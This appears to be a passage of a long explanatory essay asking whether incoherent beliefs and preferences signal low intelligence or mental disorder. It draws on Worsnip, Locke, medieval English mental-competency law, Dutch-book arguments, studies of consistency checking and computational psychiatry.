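# Incoherence as a sign of low intelligence or of mental disorder

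## What incoherence is, and the old distinction between folly and madness

Philosophers call beliefs, preferences or intentions incoherent when they do not fit together, whatever the facts of the world are. In everyday life, people often assume that someone who keeps contradicting himself must be stupid or mad. These are different charges, since plenty of people with low intelligence have no mental disorder and plenty of people with a mental disorder are clever. It is also far from obvious that self-contradiction is good evidence of either.

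A woman who is 70% sure that it will rain tomorrow and 60% sure that it will not has incoherent beliefs, because the two figures should add up to 100%. If she bets according to them, she can lose money whatever the weather. A man who prefers apples to pears, pears to cherries, and cherries to apples has incoherent preferences. He breaks the rule of transitivity, which is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Whichever of the three fruits he picks, he likes one of the others better. Intentions can also be incoherent, as when someone intends to attend a conference in Auckland, believes that flying is the only way to get there, and refuses to fly.

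A man who has read last week's forecast by mistake has a different problem. He is 95% sure of rain and 5% sure of a dry day, and he carries an umbrella all afternoon under a blue sky. He is wrong, but his beliefs are consistent with one another. His problem is ignorance, a lack of information about the world, which can leave a person wrong about a great deal but still consistent. Someone whose beliefs are inconsistent can also be right about something, since one of the woman's two figures might be exactly what the best forecasters would give.

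Worsnip (2021), in *Fitting Things Together*, distinguishes structural rationality, which means having attitudes that fit together, from substantive rationality, which means having the attitudes that one's evidence and reasons support. Way (2022), in a review of the book, explains that some philosophers reject this distinction. They think that rationality is fundamentally about responding to reasons, and that coherence matters only as a by-product. This view would look attractive if incoherent people always had at least one attitude that they shouldn't have. Worsnip denies that they always do, and Way agrees with him, though he criticizes other parts of the book.

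Worsnip also proposes a test for incoherence. A set of attitudes is incoherent if, by their nature, anyone who holds them is disposed to revise at least one on becoming aware of them all at once. The woman with the two rain forecasts should want to change a number when she sees them side by side. If Worsnip is right, incoherence lasts only when something keeps a person from being aware of the clashing attitudes together or from revising them.

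Philosophers dispute the edges of the definition, and one dispute matters for judging intelligence. A person might believe that it is raining, and that if it is raining the streets are wet, without ever having concluded that the streets are wet. Way points out that Worsnip's test seems to count her as incoherent, while many philosophers, following Gilbert Harman, deny that coherence requires people to clutter their minds with every consequence of what they believe. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that a set of unrelated attitudes contains no clash, yet is odd to call coherent, because nothing in it supports anything else. So a person may fall short of coherence without contradicting herself, because her thoughts do not connect.

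### Four explanations

Intelligence here means general cognitive ability as standard tests measure it. An IQ test includes tasks such as defining words, completing patterns, doing arithmetic and repeating strings of digits, and the tester combines the results into a score that compares the person with others of the same age. IQ tests do not usually check whether a person's preferences are circular. A mental disorder is a condition that meets clinical criteria for disturbed thought, feeling or behaviour, with distress or impairment. These criteria do not generally require contradiction either; a person with a severe phobia may have consistent beliefs. Neither definition includes incoherence, so any link between incoherence and low intelligence or disorder has to be established by evidence.

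If a shopkeeper sees a customer choose apples over pears, pears over cherries, and cherries over apples, those choices form a choice cycle. The cycle does not by itself prove that the customer has cyclic preferences, and it could have come about in at least four ways.

One possible explanation is ignorance. Perhaps she took the cherries over the apples because she thought the cherries were sweet, then learned they were sour and took the pears over them. Each choice made sense given what she knew, and the cycle appears only when an observer combines choices made on different information.

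Another is limited ability. This is easier to picture with insurance policies than with fruit, because policies differ in price, cover and small print. Someone who can't hold all of these in mind at once may settle one comparison on price and the next on cover, and end up with circular preferences without wanting to.

Mental disorder could cause incoherence less uniformly. A conviction that somebody has poisoned the cherries, or a dread that comes and goes, might determine one comparison while ordinary taste determines the others.

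A cycle can also come from unstable responding, where the customer was bored, hardly cared, or pointed at random. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a person who tosses a fair coin for each choice will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. If we ask her again tomorrow, the cycle will probably be gone.

A single contradiction may come from ignorance, limited ability, guessing or illness. In principle, one can tell these causes apart. New information should cure ignorance, a simpler presentation should help someone of limited ability, and repeated questioning should expose a person who is guessing. In practice, the causes mix, since people who find a task too hard start to guess, and an illness can slow a person's thinking or cut her off from news of the world.

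### Locke on madness

The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704), who had taken up medicine as a young man at Oxford, made the best-known attempt to separate folly from madness by the way people reason. *John Locke's Account of Madness* (Tabb, 2023) describes how the leading physicians of his day blamed madness on damage to the lower faculties of the mind, usually the imagination, which they located in the brain, the nerves or the bodily fluids. They believed that reason itself stayed whole, though hidden. One French physician compared it to the sun, which loses none of its brightness in an eclipse.

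Locke came to put the fault in the ideas instead. In notebooks that he kept while travelling in France in the 1670s, he asked at what stage of thinking madness gets in. He ruled out the stage at which the senses deliver simple ideas, and he ruled out the stage at which people draw conclusions. What remained was the proposition, the point at which a person takes an idea to be true of something in the world. Tabb traces this account from the notebooks into the first three editions of Locke's *Essay concerning Human Understanding*, where madmen put together wrong ideas but "argue and reason right from them", while "idiots" form few propositions or none and "reason scarce at all". ("Idiot" was then a term of law and philosophy as well as an insult.)

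His example is a man who thinks that he is a king. Spelled out, the man's reasoning goes like this:

1. I am a king.
2. People owe a king attendance, respect and obedience.
3. So the people around me owe me attendance, respect and obedience.

The man's belief that he is a king is false, but the general statement about kings was true enough in Locke's England, and the conclusion follows. His indignation also follows if the people around him fail to bow. A real king could go through the same three lines and be right at every one, so an examiner who checked only the step from premises to conclusion could not tell the two men apart. Locke also describes people who believed their bodies were glass and took exactly the care that a glass body would need.

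On Locke's view, then, faulty inference is a sign of folly rather than madness. The madman may be coherent, and his error is closer to that of the man with last week's forecast, since both start from something false. But the madman's false belief came from his own imagination rather than an old newspaper, and new information will probably not correct it.

Locke's account shows at most that a madman may be coherent. Locke also says that a man can be sober and sensible on every subject but one, and such a man presumably remembers his parents, his trade and the street where he grew up. Those memories fit poorly with his belief that he is a king. Locke's example shows only that he reasons correctly from the delusion, not that the delusion fits with his other beliefs. Locke's "idiot" is short of thoughts, and someone with very few beliefs has little to contradict. His failure to draw conclusions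 is like the disputed example of the wet streets, not the plain contradiction between the two rain forecasts. So neither figure has to be incoherent in the strict sense, and Locke gives no rule for what self-contradiction shows. He also based the contrast on a handful of examples and did not count cases.

Locke added a chapter to the fourth edition of the *Essay*, in 1700, to explain how the wrong ideas get joined. He called the process the association of ideas. Reason traces the connections between ideas that belong together, but chance, habit or a strong passion can join other ideas so that one never comes to mind without the other. A man who makes himself ill on honey may later feel sick at its name. He knows why if this happened when he was an adult, but had it happened in childhood, he would think he was born with the aversion. Locke also describes a young man who learned to dance in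 a room with an old trunk in it, and could later dance well only if that trunk, or one like it, was in its place.

Locke calls this madness, and he apologises for the harsh word because he finds some of it in nearly everyone. He thinks almost anyone would seem fit for Bedlam (the London asylum) if they always behaved as they do on certain occasions. Tabb argues that historians have wrongly read into Locke David Hume's later theory that association drives thinking in general. For Locke, association is a fault, and healthy thinking joins ideas by comparing and judging them.

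In his later account, Locke says that only time can dissolve an association, and that reasoning with the sufferer is like preaching ease to a man on the rack. If he is right, showing someone a clash among her own beliefs may sometimes do nothing, though on Worsnip's test it ought to prompt her to revise one of them. Bad associations can also produce very coherent systems of belief, so Locke did not treat coherence as a sign of a sound mind. He was thinking of the warring religious and philosophical sects of his century when he wrote that association gives "Consistency to Nonsense".

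### The older division in English law

By then, English lawyers had been separating the two conditions for some four centuries without asking how anyone reasoned. They relied on *Prerogativa Regis. Of the King's Prerogative*, a statute of uncertain date, traditionally assigned to 1324. It gave the king custody of the lands of "natural fools" and let him keep the profits. If a person had once had his wits and lost them, the king had to look after the land and "take nothing to his own use" (quoted in Buhrer 2014, *Law and Mental Competency in Late Medieval England*). Parliament did not repeal the two chapters containing these rules until 1959.

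Blackstone (1765), in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, bases the difference on when the condition began and whether it might lift. An "idiot" has had no understanding since birth, and lawyers presumed that he would never gain any. A "lunatic" has had understanding and lost the use of it through disease, grief or accident. Because he might recover, the king held his property only as a trustee and owed him an account of the profits. Lawyers paid special attention to lucid intervals, the periods when a disturbed person regains his reason. Blackstone adds that juries seldom found anyone an "idiot" from birth, which spared the family the loss of the income.

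The tests for an "idiot" were tests of simple knowledge and skill. Brydall (1700) lists them in *Non compos mentis*, a law book from the same year as Locke's chapter on association. They covered whether the person could count twenty pence, name his father or mother, and say how old he was. Being able to read, measure a length of cloth or name the days of the week counted in his favour. He did not have to show that his opinions agreed with one another. Brydall also reports a rule that a person could not make a will if he was so simple that others could make him believe that an ass can fly or that trees once walked. This rule treated a false belief as evidence of folly, whereas Locke would look for failures of reasoning.

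The case of Emma de Beston, a widow from Bishop's Lynn in Norfolk, which Buhrer reconstructs from the court records, shows how badly such tests could go wrong. In 1382 a royal official found that she had not been an "idiot" from birth but had become one four years earlier, and the Crown put her uncle in charge of her property. The townspeople hid her. A petition on her behalf accused the uncle of wanting her goods to pay his debts, and the mayor insisted that she was of sound mind and could tell good from evil. After a second examination, in July 1383, the jury found her an "idiot". She had said that a week has seven days but could not name them, and she did not know how many shillings there were in forty pence. Asked whether she would rather have twenty silver groats or forty pence, she answered that they were worth the same, although the groats, at four pence each, were worth twice as much.

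Buhrer objects that the questions about money tested familiarity with money rather than intelligence. The shilling was not yet a coin, only a unit in merchants' accounts, and few people outside trade handled groats. A woman of ordinary intelligence could have given the same replies. This doesn't explain all of Emma's answers, since she also said that she had a son and did not know his name, and Buhrer accepts that no one can now tell whether she would meet the modern criteria for intellectual disability. But the jurors could not tell from her answers about money whether she was unable to work out the sum or had never needed to know what a groat was worth.

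## Why incoherence is thought to differ from ignorance

The jurors who examined Emma de Beston could not tell whether she was unable to do the sum or had never handled the coins. An examiner who catches someone in a contradiction seems to escape this problem. Nobody has to know the weather to see that a 70% chance of rain does not go with a 60% chance of no rain. This suggests an argument that incoherence, unlike a false belief, reveals something about the person:

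1. A person can find a clash among her own attitudes without learning any new facts.
2. So a lack of facts does not excuse the clash.
3. So the fault lies in her thinking.

Ignorance excuses some mistakes. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's encyclopedia article *Structural Rationality* retells a case from the philosopher John Broome, in which Lois is about to eat fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is an excellent reason not to eat the fish, but Lois doesn't know about it, so it would be odd to call her irrational for eating it. If Lois instead believes that the fish will make her ill, intends to stay well, and still intends to eat it, something is wrong whether or not the fish contains salmonella.

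In the changed story Lois falls short of structural rationality. Substantive rationality, which depends on a person's evidence and reasons, is much harder for an outsider to judge. Whether a student is sensible to aim for medical school depends on what she knows about her chances, the costs and whether she would like the work. But if she intends to go, believes that she has to sit the entrance exam, and does not intend to sit it, an outsider can see that this is irrational without knowing anything else about her.

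Kiesewetter and Worsnip also describe Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is legitimate. A left-liberal will think he is right about income tax, an anarcho-capitalist will think he is right about taxes in general, and someone with no politics may have no opinion. All three can agree that he should not believe both. This is attractive to anyone who wants to judge a mind fairly, because they can identify the incoherence without having to be right about tax.

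It is less clear why the combination is a fault. One explanation, which Kiesewetter defends, is that a clash guarantees that at least one of the attitudes goes against the person's evidence or reasons. Evidence never supports both a belief and its denial, so Ravi must have at least one attitude that his evidence or reasons don't support. Critics answer with cases where each attitude is reasonable by itself. Suppose the evidence about tomorrow is loose enough to allow either 60% or 61% confidence in rain, and so either 40% or 39% confidence in a dry day. Someone who is 61% sure of rain and 40% sure of a dry day has two reasonable levels of confidence that add up to 101%. Kiesewetter replies that loose evidence calls for a range instead of an exact figure. If the critics are right, an examiner who finds a clash can't conclude that the person has misjudged any particular piece of evidence.

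### Seeing the clash and keeping it

Worsnip's own explanation is his awareness test. According to this test, part of having attitudes that clash is being disposed to revise one of them on seeing them together. *What is (in)coherence?*, a paper Worsnip wrote before his book, calls the required awareness full transparency. A person meets this condition when she knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without deceiving herself or keeping one of them in a separate compartment of her mind. She need not know that they break any rule.

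His example of cyclic preferences is a philosopher deciding how to spend Saturday. When he compares working on his article with volunteering at a homeless shelter, he prefers the article, because it seems important and he can work on it in pyjamas. When he compares volunteering with watching old episodes of a television series, volunteering seems the only decent choice. But when he compares the article with television, he prefers television, because the article looks like hard work after a long week and nobody is morally obliged to write one. If he thinks about all three at once, he will feel some pressure to change his mind. But he may instead reject the shelter for the article, then the article for television, and spend the day watching television without ever comparing it with the shelter.

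There is nothing stupid or mad about this man. He took the comparisons one at a time, as most people do.

Someone who sees the contradiction and still seems to keep both beliefs is harder to explain. Suppose a man says, with apparent sincerity, that his brother is dead and that his brother is alive, and is untroubled when someone puts the two statements side by side. Worsnip thinks that in a plain case like this, either the man is not fully aware of what he believes or he doesn't believe both things. One of the apparent beliefs may be a wish, a pretence or something he is supposing for the moment. This complicates diagnosis, because the people who seem most incoherent, those who are unmoved when a contradiction is pointed out, may not have contradictory beliefs at all.

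An obvious objection to Worsnip's account is that a few philosophers say they believe certain contradictions, and they have thought about the matter a good deal more than most people. Worsnip replies that any theory of belief will imply that some people misdescribe their own minds, and that a reader who finds such a philosopher's two beliefs easy to understand should doubt that they are incoherent. This reply is fair, but it makes the account very hard to refute, since he can reclassify each apparent counterexample. He accepts something like this, because he offers the account as a way to interpret what people say and do, not as a prediction. It is therefore not a finding about how people behave when they notice a contradiction.

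Worsnip is less strict about weakness of will. A smoker can believe that she ought to stop, have no intention of stopping, and be fully aware of both. Worsnip allows that the disposition to revise can be weak in such cases, so something may block it, and he counts the combination as only mildly incoherent. He is inclined to be stricter about plain contradictions, but says that a reader could treat them the same way and still hold a version of his view. On that version, the man with the brother might have both beliefs after all, with something preventing him from revising them. Worsnip's account doesn't specify the obstacle, which could be fear, exhaustion, illness, or trouble holding two thoughts together long enough to compare them.

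Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, objects that the test also classifies some people as irrational who are not. Someone can want to go skiing without yet believing that she wants to. Once she is fully aware of the desire, she will form the belief, so the combination does not survive awareness, even though nothing was wrong with it. Fink proposes instead that attitudes are irrational together when they cannot all succeed. A belief succeeds only if it is true, and an intention only if the person carries it out, so two contradictory beliefs cannot both succeed. His full account also requires that it be transparent to the person that the attitudes cannot all succeed.

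That last condition matters in practice. Suppose an examiner finds a contradiction by comparing a person's answer on page two of a questionnaire with one on page nine. She probably never noticed it. On Worsnip's view the two beliefs are still incoherent, because she would be disposed to drop one if she saw them together, but on Fink's view she is not yet irrational.

### Two certain losses

Economists and decision theorists usually explain what is wrong with incoherence in terms of money. The woman with the two rain forecasts is 70% sure that it will rain and 60% sure that it will stay dry. She therefore considers 70p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it stays dry, and a bookmaker sells her both at those prices.

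| | Paid for the two tickets | Received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | £1.30 | £1 | loses 30p |
| It stays dry | £1.30 | £1 | loses 30p |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Her loss is the amount by which her two figures together exceed 100%. If they added up to less than 100%, the bookmaker could profit by buying the tickets from her instead.

The man with last week's forecast, who was 95% sure of rain and 5% sure of a dry day, would pay 95p and 5p for the same two tickets. If he buys both, he pays £1 and gets £1 back. He can still lose if he buys only the rain ticket and the day is dry, and he is then down 95p, more than three times what the woman lost. The difference between ignorance and incoherence is clearest in what the bookmaker has to know to be certain of a profit. He has to know something about the weather to profit from the man, but only her two numbers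 to profit from the woman.

A money pump does the same to preferences. The man who prefers apples to pears, pears to cherries and cherries to apples starts with an apple and some money. He pays 10p to swap the apple for a cherry, 10p to swap the cherry for a pear, and 10p to swap the pear for an apple. He now has an apple again and 30p less. If nothing changes, he will make the same trades again and lose another 30p each time.

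The woman loses only if she buys each ticket without thinking about the other, and the man only if he never considers where he started. Each must also face an opponent who knows exactly what is in the victim's mind. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that a number of philosophers therefore think the losses only reveal the irrationality. The woman's forecasts would be just as incoherent if there were no bookmaker. There is also no obvious way to exploit some kinds of incoherence, such as the smoker's, to cause a sure loss. A sure loss is good evidence of incoherence, but it is a poor explanation of what the fault is.

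### Clashes that are too hard to find

The argument began from the claim that a person can find contradictions in her own thinking without new facts. In one sense this is true of every contradiction, since she already holds the conflicting views, but finding one can take more time than anyone has.

The textbook way to check whether a set of statements could all be true is a truth table, which has one line for every combination of true and false. Ten independent statements need 1,024 lines, and each further statement doubles the number. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. In twenty billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. It could not finish the table for 138 statements, which has more than 3 × 10⁴¹. He roughly estimated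 that an adult's mind holds over two million items, counting words, facts, memories and goals.

Comparing beliefs in pairs is quicker, though still hopeless as a way of life. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, a review from 2016, consider a person who knows 150 people and has twenty beliefs about each. That makes 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs. At one second a pair the job would take about 156 eight-hour days. (The review gives over six years, which is a slip.)

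Pairs are not enough anyway. Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, give an example based on the Chernobyl disaster, where engineers went on believing that the reactor was in one piece after firemen had shown them lumps of graphite from inside it:

- If the reactor is intact, then it is safe.
- If the reactor is safe, then there is no graphite outside it.
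- The reactor is intact, and there is some graphite outside it.

Three beliefs can be inconsistent even when any two of them could both be true, so someone who checked only pairs would find nothing wrong. With 3,000 beliefs there are about 4.5 billion sets of three, and checking them at one second each would take more than 140 years without a break.

One reply is that a truth table is about the slowest way to check consistency. Computer programs use shortcuts that settle many much larger problems in seconds, although nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. People use shortcuts too. They keep their beliefs about golf separate from their beliefs about Walt Whitman, as Johnson-Laird and colleagues put it, and hope to stay consistent at least within each subject. As a result, contradictions between subjects can go unnoticed for years.

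A better reply is to require less consistency. Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981) argues that a believer has to remove some inconsistencies but not all, and that someone with ordinary aims would be irrational to try to remove them all, because she has more urgent things to do. A lapse is worse the easier it was to avoid. Suppose a man believes that the landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet, and he knows that he is playing it. If he has both thoughts in mind, he ought to conclude that the landlord will be angry. If he hasn't thought about the landlord's reaction for months, he has more of an excuse for failing to do so.

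So the argument works best for clashes that are easy to see, but a clash can be hard to see even in a short description. Johnson-Laird and colleagues think that people test a description by imagining one situation in which all of it is true. People keep track of what is true in that situation, on this theory, and forget what has to be false. In one experiment, participants judged whether three sentences about an object, such as a chair, could all be true together. They were right 97% of the time when the situation the theory predicts they would imagine first fitted all three sentences, and 39% when they had to reject it and look for another.

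Other problems in the same research produced illusions. Suppose that exactly one of these two claims is true: the tray is portable, or the tray is not both beautiful and heavy. Could the tray be portable and not beautiful? Most people would say yes. But a tray that is not beautiful is not both beautiful and heavy, so both claims would be true, when only one can be. Participants got 27% of such problems right, against 86% of similar problems that did not invite this kind of mistake, and only 11 of the 459 participants went against the trend. The puzzles are artificial, and the experiments did not compare more and less intelligent participants, but they do show that people who are not ill can miss a contradiction in two sentences with every relevant fact in front of them.

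### Clashes that a missing fact explains

In *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979), the American philosopher Saul Kripke described a case where missing information does seem to excuse a contradiction. Pierre grows up in France, speaking only French, and hears such wonderful things about a city called Londres that he comes to believe it is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and comes to believe that London is not pretty. He never finds out that London is Londres, and he still agrees with everything he used to say in French.

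Pierre could be an outstanding logician and still find nothing to correct, however long he examined his beliefs, because he doesn't know the geographical fact that the two names refer to one city. Anyone who does know this will be tempted to say that he believes London to be both pretty and not pretty.

Kripke left the puzzle about Pierre open. Philosophers who want to keep the argument can say that Pierre's beliefs do not really contradict each other, because he thinks of London in two different ways. This preserves the claim that people can find their own contradictions by reflection, but makes it harder for anyone else to know when there is a contradiction. Philosophers who think that a belief about London is simply about the city, however the believer pictures it, have to accept that a flawless reasoner can contradict himself.

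Everyday cases like Pierre's are common. A patient might tell a nurse that he never takes paracetamol and that he takes two Panadol every night. The nurse knows that Panadol is a brand of paracetamol, but if the patient doesn't, he is no more confused than Pierre. Before treating a contradiction as a sign of poor thinking, an observer needs to know that the person would recognise it, and that may depend on the kind of worldly knowledge that Emma de Beston lacked.

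### Clashes that the evidence supports

In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains some mistakes. Her beliefs cannot all be true, because if every claim in the book is right, the preface is wrong. Yet she knows all the facts she needs and sees the inconsistency.

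It is hard to say what the author should change. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99% sure of each. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so she should be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. To become consistent, she would have to drop a claim for which she has excellent evidence or believe that the book has no mistakes, and either would make her less reasonable.

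The author's degrees of confidence, unlike those of the woman with the two rain forecasts, fit together. Her beliefs become inconsistent only when she treats being 99% sure of a claim as believing it outright. Some philosophers conclude that she never believed the claims outright and merely thought each of them very likely. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report two other responses. John MacFarlane takes it as a case where the demand to follow the evidence conflicts with the demand to be consistent. Worsnip has argued that she is not even structurally irrational, so logical inconsistency is different from incoherence. He needs some such view because she can be fully aware of her beliefs and feel no pressure to give any of them up.

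If either MacFarlane or Worsnip is right, a person can have inconsistent beliefs because she has followed her evidence well. The same may be true of anyone who has many opinions and believes, because she has been wrong before, that some of them are false. Without that belief about her own errors, she would be more consistent but would understand her own record less well.

### Too much incoherence to count as belief

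The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that we could ever be sure that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time. To work out what somebody believes or wants from what he does, we have to assume that his attitudes mostly fit together. Worsnip gives the example of Tim, who intends to drink a beer and walks towards the fridge. We conclude that he believes there is beer in the fridge. If we didn't assume that his beliefs and intentions fit together, we could just as easily conclude that he believes the fridge is empty and the beer is in the garage.

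The assumption often turns out to be correct when behaviour looks contradictory. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple in it, and he takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. His preference seems to reverse when a second apple is added, but both choices make sense if he was brought up not to take the last piece.

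Davidson's point implies a limit on how much incoherence anyone can discover. If a person's words and actions fitted no pattern at all, an observer would have no grounds for saying that he believed anything in particular, and so could not say that his beliefs contradicted each other. She might equally suspect that she had misunderstood him.

Cherniak thinks that Davidson requires too much consistency. People often speak and act in ways that we can best explain by supposing that their preferences are inconsistent. This may happen because the logical connections are hard to see, or because the person recalls different beliefs in different situations. But we can't make sense of someone who tolerates contradictions without limit, because for any belief that we expected him to act on, he might have an opposite belief and act on that. Other philosophers reject even this minimum. If Cherniak is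 right, the easiest inconsistencies to establish are isolated ones in people who otherwise show ordinary good sense, and nearly everybody has these.

### Lapses and lack of ability

L. Jonathan Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, accepted that people make mistakes in reasoning but denied that this shows anything wrong with their ability to reason. Linguists similarly hold that a speaker who loses her way mid-sentence still knows the grammar of her language. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), Cohen argued that our standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's considered judgements about which inferences are acceptable. A theory of what ordinary people are capable of would rest on the same judgements, so an experiment could never show that their underlying competence falls short of the standards. It could show only that they slipped, misread the question,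 fell for a trick or lacked some special training.

Some well-known results seem to fit Cohen's view. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants see four cards and a rule of the form "if a then b", and must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, reports that more than 90% choose wrongly. When the psychologists Griggs and Cox used a rule about the legal drinking age instead, 75% of their students chose correctly. On Cohen's view, people who fail the abstract version are able to reason properly, but its abstractness keeps them from doing so.

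Success with a familiar rule may instead come from a talent for catching cheats, and may have little to do with the general logical competence that Cohen had in mind. Arkes and colleagues describe a version of the task with the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Participants who took the part of an employee mostly checked the people who had worked and the people who had not had a day off, as logic requires. Those who took the part of the employer mostly checked the people who had not worked and the people who had taken a day off. Logically those cards are useless, but an employer who suspects cheating would want to see them.

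Not all mistakes are like slips. People who slip usually accept correction, but Wason complained of his participants' "incorrigible conviction that they are right when they are, in fact, wrong". Arkes and colleagues are otherwise sympathetic to ordinary reasoners, but they disagree that biases are impossible to demonstrate.

Cohen's argument is also of limited use to a doctor or a judge, because he was defending ordinary adults as a group. Even if he was right about them, the particular person a doctor has to assess might have an ability well below the usual level. A single mistake is still weak evidence about that person. Sullivan-Bissett mentions the well-known Linda problem, in which 85% of participants thought it more likely that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This is incoherent, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but most people make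 the error, so a doctor can't use it to identify the few who have low intelligence or a disorder.

### Whether incoherence costs anything

If incoherence were a serious fault, one would expect incoherent people to suffer for it, but Arkes and colleagues found little evidence that they do. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and transitivity showed a real person being repeatedly exploited because of cyclic choices. They also asked the mailing list of a society for research on judgement, which had about 1,000 members, for examples of incoherence that had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Members suggested ten studies, and the reviewers thought only one worth a closer look.

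The most useful results concern preference reversals. Someone says that she would choose lottery A, which offers a good chance of a small prize, over lottery B, which offers a small chance of a big one, but her lowest selling price is $3 for A and $5 for B. A trader sells her B for $5, lets her swap it for A, and buys A back for $3. She has lost $2 and has no ticket. Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four of which had tested whether people lost money because of them. In one, a third of choices were reversals at first. The rate halved after three rounds of this kind of trading and fell below 5% after the ninth. In another, reversals disappeared after three rounds in all but 2 of the 54 participants. In the oldest of the four, the average cost of a reversal fell by 39%, but people made reversals about as often as before.

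False beliefs can do far more damage than incoherent ones. One example in the review is the South African government under Thabo Mbeki, which doubted that HIV causes AIDS and delayed treatment. The delay caused an estimated 330,000 deaths. Yet a person who is 99% sure that HIV is harmless and 1% sure that it isn't has coherent beliefs. In a study of 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate screening was uncorrelated with the accuracy of those beliefs, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

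This evidence is weaker than it may sound. As the reviewers say, a lack of evidence of harm does not show that there is none, and hardly anyone had looked for it. A defender of the money pump can also point out that it was meant to show that a person with cyclic preferences would have to accept the trades if she kept those preferences and acted on them. It was not meant to predict what real people do, and they avoid the losses by changing their minds. This happened in most of the trading experiments, and it is roughly what Worsnip's account would lead one to expect.

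The trading experiments suggest that an examiner will learn more from what a person does after her conflicting preferences have lost her money than from the conflict itself. Most of the participants who reversed their preferences stopped within a few rounds, so they had been careless or new to the task. The two who carried on are more interesting, but they may have misunderstood the rules, enjoyed the game, or not cared about the money, and an examiner can't tell which from the number of reversals.

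The same difficulty remains in the best case for the argument. Suppose that someone shows the woman her two rain forecasts side by side. She knows what the words mean and that both figures are about the same day, and she keeps both. She isn't missing a fact, doing a long calculation, or writing a book with 300 claims in it, so something is wrong with how she is handling the question. But this reasoning doesn't show whether she can't add percentages, is answering at random to end the conversation, or is too frightened of floods to give up the higher number. *Toward a Cognitive Science of Beliefs* makes the similar point that what people say and do may not be enough to determine where seemingly irrational beliefs come from.

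## Mental disorder as wrong aims, faulty reasoning or bad information

A woman has barely left her flat for a month because she is afraid someone will attack her in the street. Her neighbours think she is mad. Whether she is incoherent depends on how likely she thinks an attack is and how bad she thinks it would be.

Suppose a woman values a safe trip out at 10, staying at home at 0 and being attacked at −200. If she puts the chance of an attack at 1%, going out is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = +7.9 on average, so by her own values she should go. If she puts it at 10%, going out is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, and she should stay in. The two options are equally good when the chance is one in 21, or just under 5%. If she believes the 10% figure and stays at home, she may be badly wrong about the danger on her street, but her choice fits her beliefs and values.

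This calculation comes from Bayesian decision theory, which researchers in computational psychiatry (the study of mental disorder with mathematical models) use as a standard of good choice. Schulz and Dayan (2020) describe the steps in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*. A person combines her prior beliefs (what she thought before the latest evidence) with what she observes to work out what the world is probably like. She then predicts how good each action's results would be over the long run, and takes the action with the best expected result.

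Huys, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry*, use the theory to sort the failures of decision-making in mental disorder into three classes. A person may frame the task wrongly, solve it by faulty means, or have learned from misleading experience. Schulz and Dayan call these the wrong problem, the wrong solution and the wrong environment. Any of them could keep a woman indoors:

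| | Chance of attack, as she sees it | Cost of an attack to her | Value of going out, by her own figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong problem | 1% | 1,000 | −0.1 |
| Wrong environment | 10% | 200 | −11 |
| Wrong solution | 1% | 200 | +7.9 |

Only the woman in the last row is incoherent, because she stays at home although her own beliefs and values favour going out.

The woman in the first row is right about the street but dreads an attack five times as much as the others do. Schulz and Dayan suggest that some anxiety works like this. A person whose main aim is to avoid catastrophe will take precautions that other people find unreasonable.

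The woman in the second row may have grown up somewhere dangerous. Schulz and Dayan describe an experiment in which children could have a reward now or wait for a better one. Children who had reason to expect the later reward waited considerably longer than children tested in unreliable conditions. Taking the immediate reward makes sense if adults keep breaking their promises. But a child who moves to a more reliable home and keeps doing this may never find out that waiting would now bring the better reward. In the same way, a woman who never goes out gets no evidence that her new street is safe, so her sensible precautions prolong the ignorance she suffers from.

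The last row covers faulty reasoning, which affects everyone. Working out the exact best action is far too hard in most real situations, so people take shortcuts. One shortcut is to repeat whatever has turned out well before, without tracking why. This is quick but adapts slowly, and a person may continue a habit after learning that it no longer works. Thinking ahead adapts at once, but it takes time and uses a lot of working memory. The woman in the last row might know that the danger has passed but stay indoors out of habit. An illness could make her rely too much on habit, but so could a poor working memory, and her incoherence would look the same in both cases.

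The three classes overlap. In one experiment that Schulz and Dayan cite, a cup of food moved away at twice a chick's speed when the chick approached, and moved closer when the chick walked away. Chicks approach food automatically, so they drove the cup away. Schulz and Dayan count this as a case of the wrong environment, because the instinct suits food that stays put. They add that people make similar mistakes. A person who understood how the cup moved and still walked towards it would be acting against her own beliefs, which is incoherent whatever the cause.

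### Sound reasoning from a bad start

In *The computational psychiatry of reward*, Moutoussis, Story and Dolan (2015) give the example of a researcher who reasons correctly but reaches a bleak conclusion. He thinks he is equally likely to be worthy or worthless, and that worthy people get appreciated and worthless people get rejected. When a journal turns down his paper, he concludes that he is worthless.

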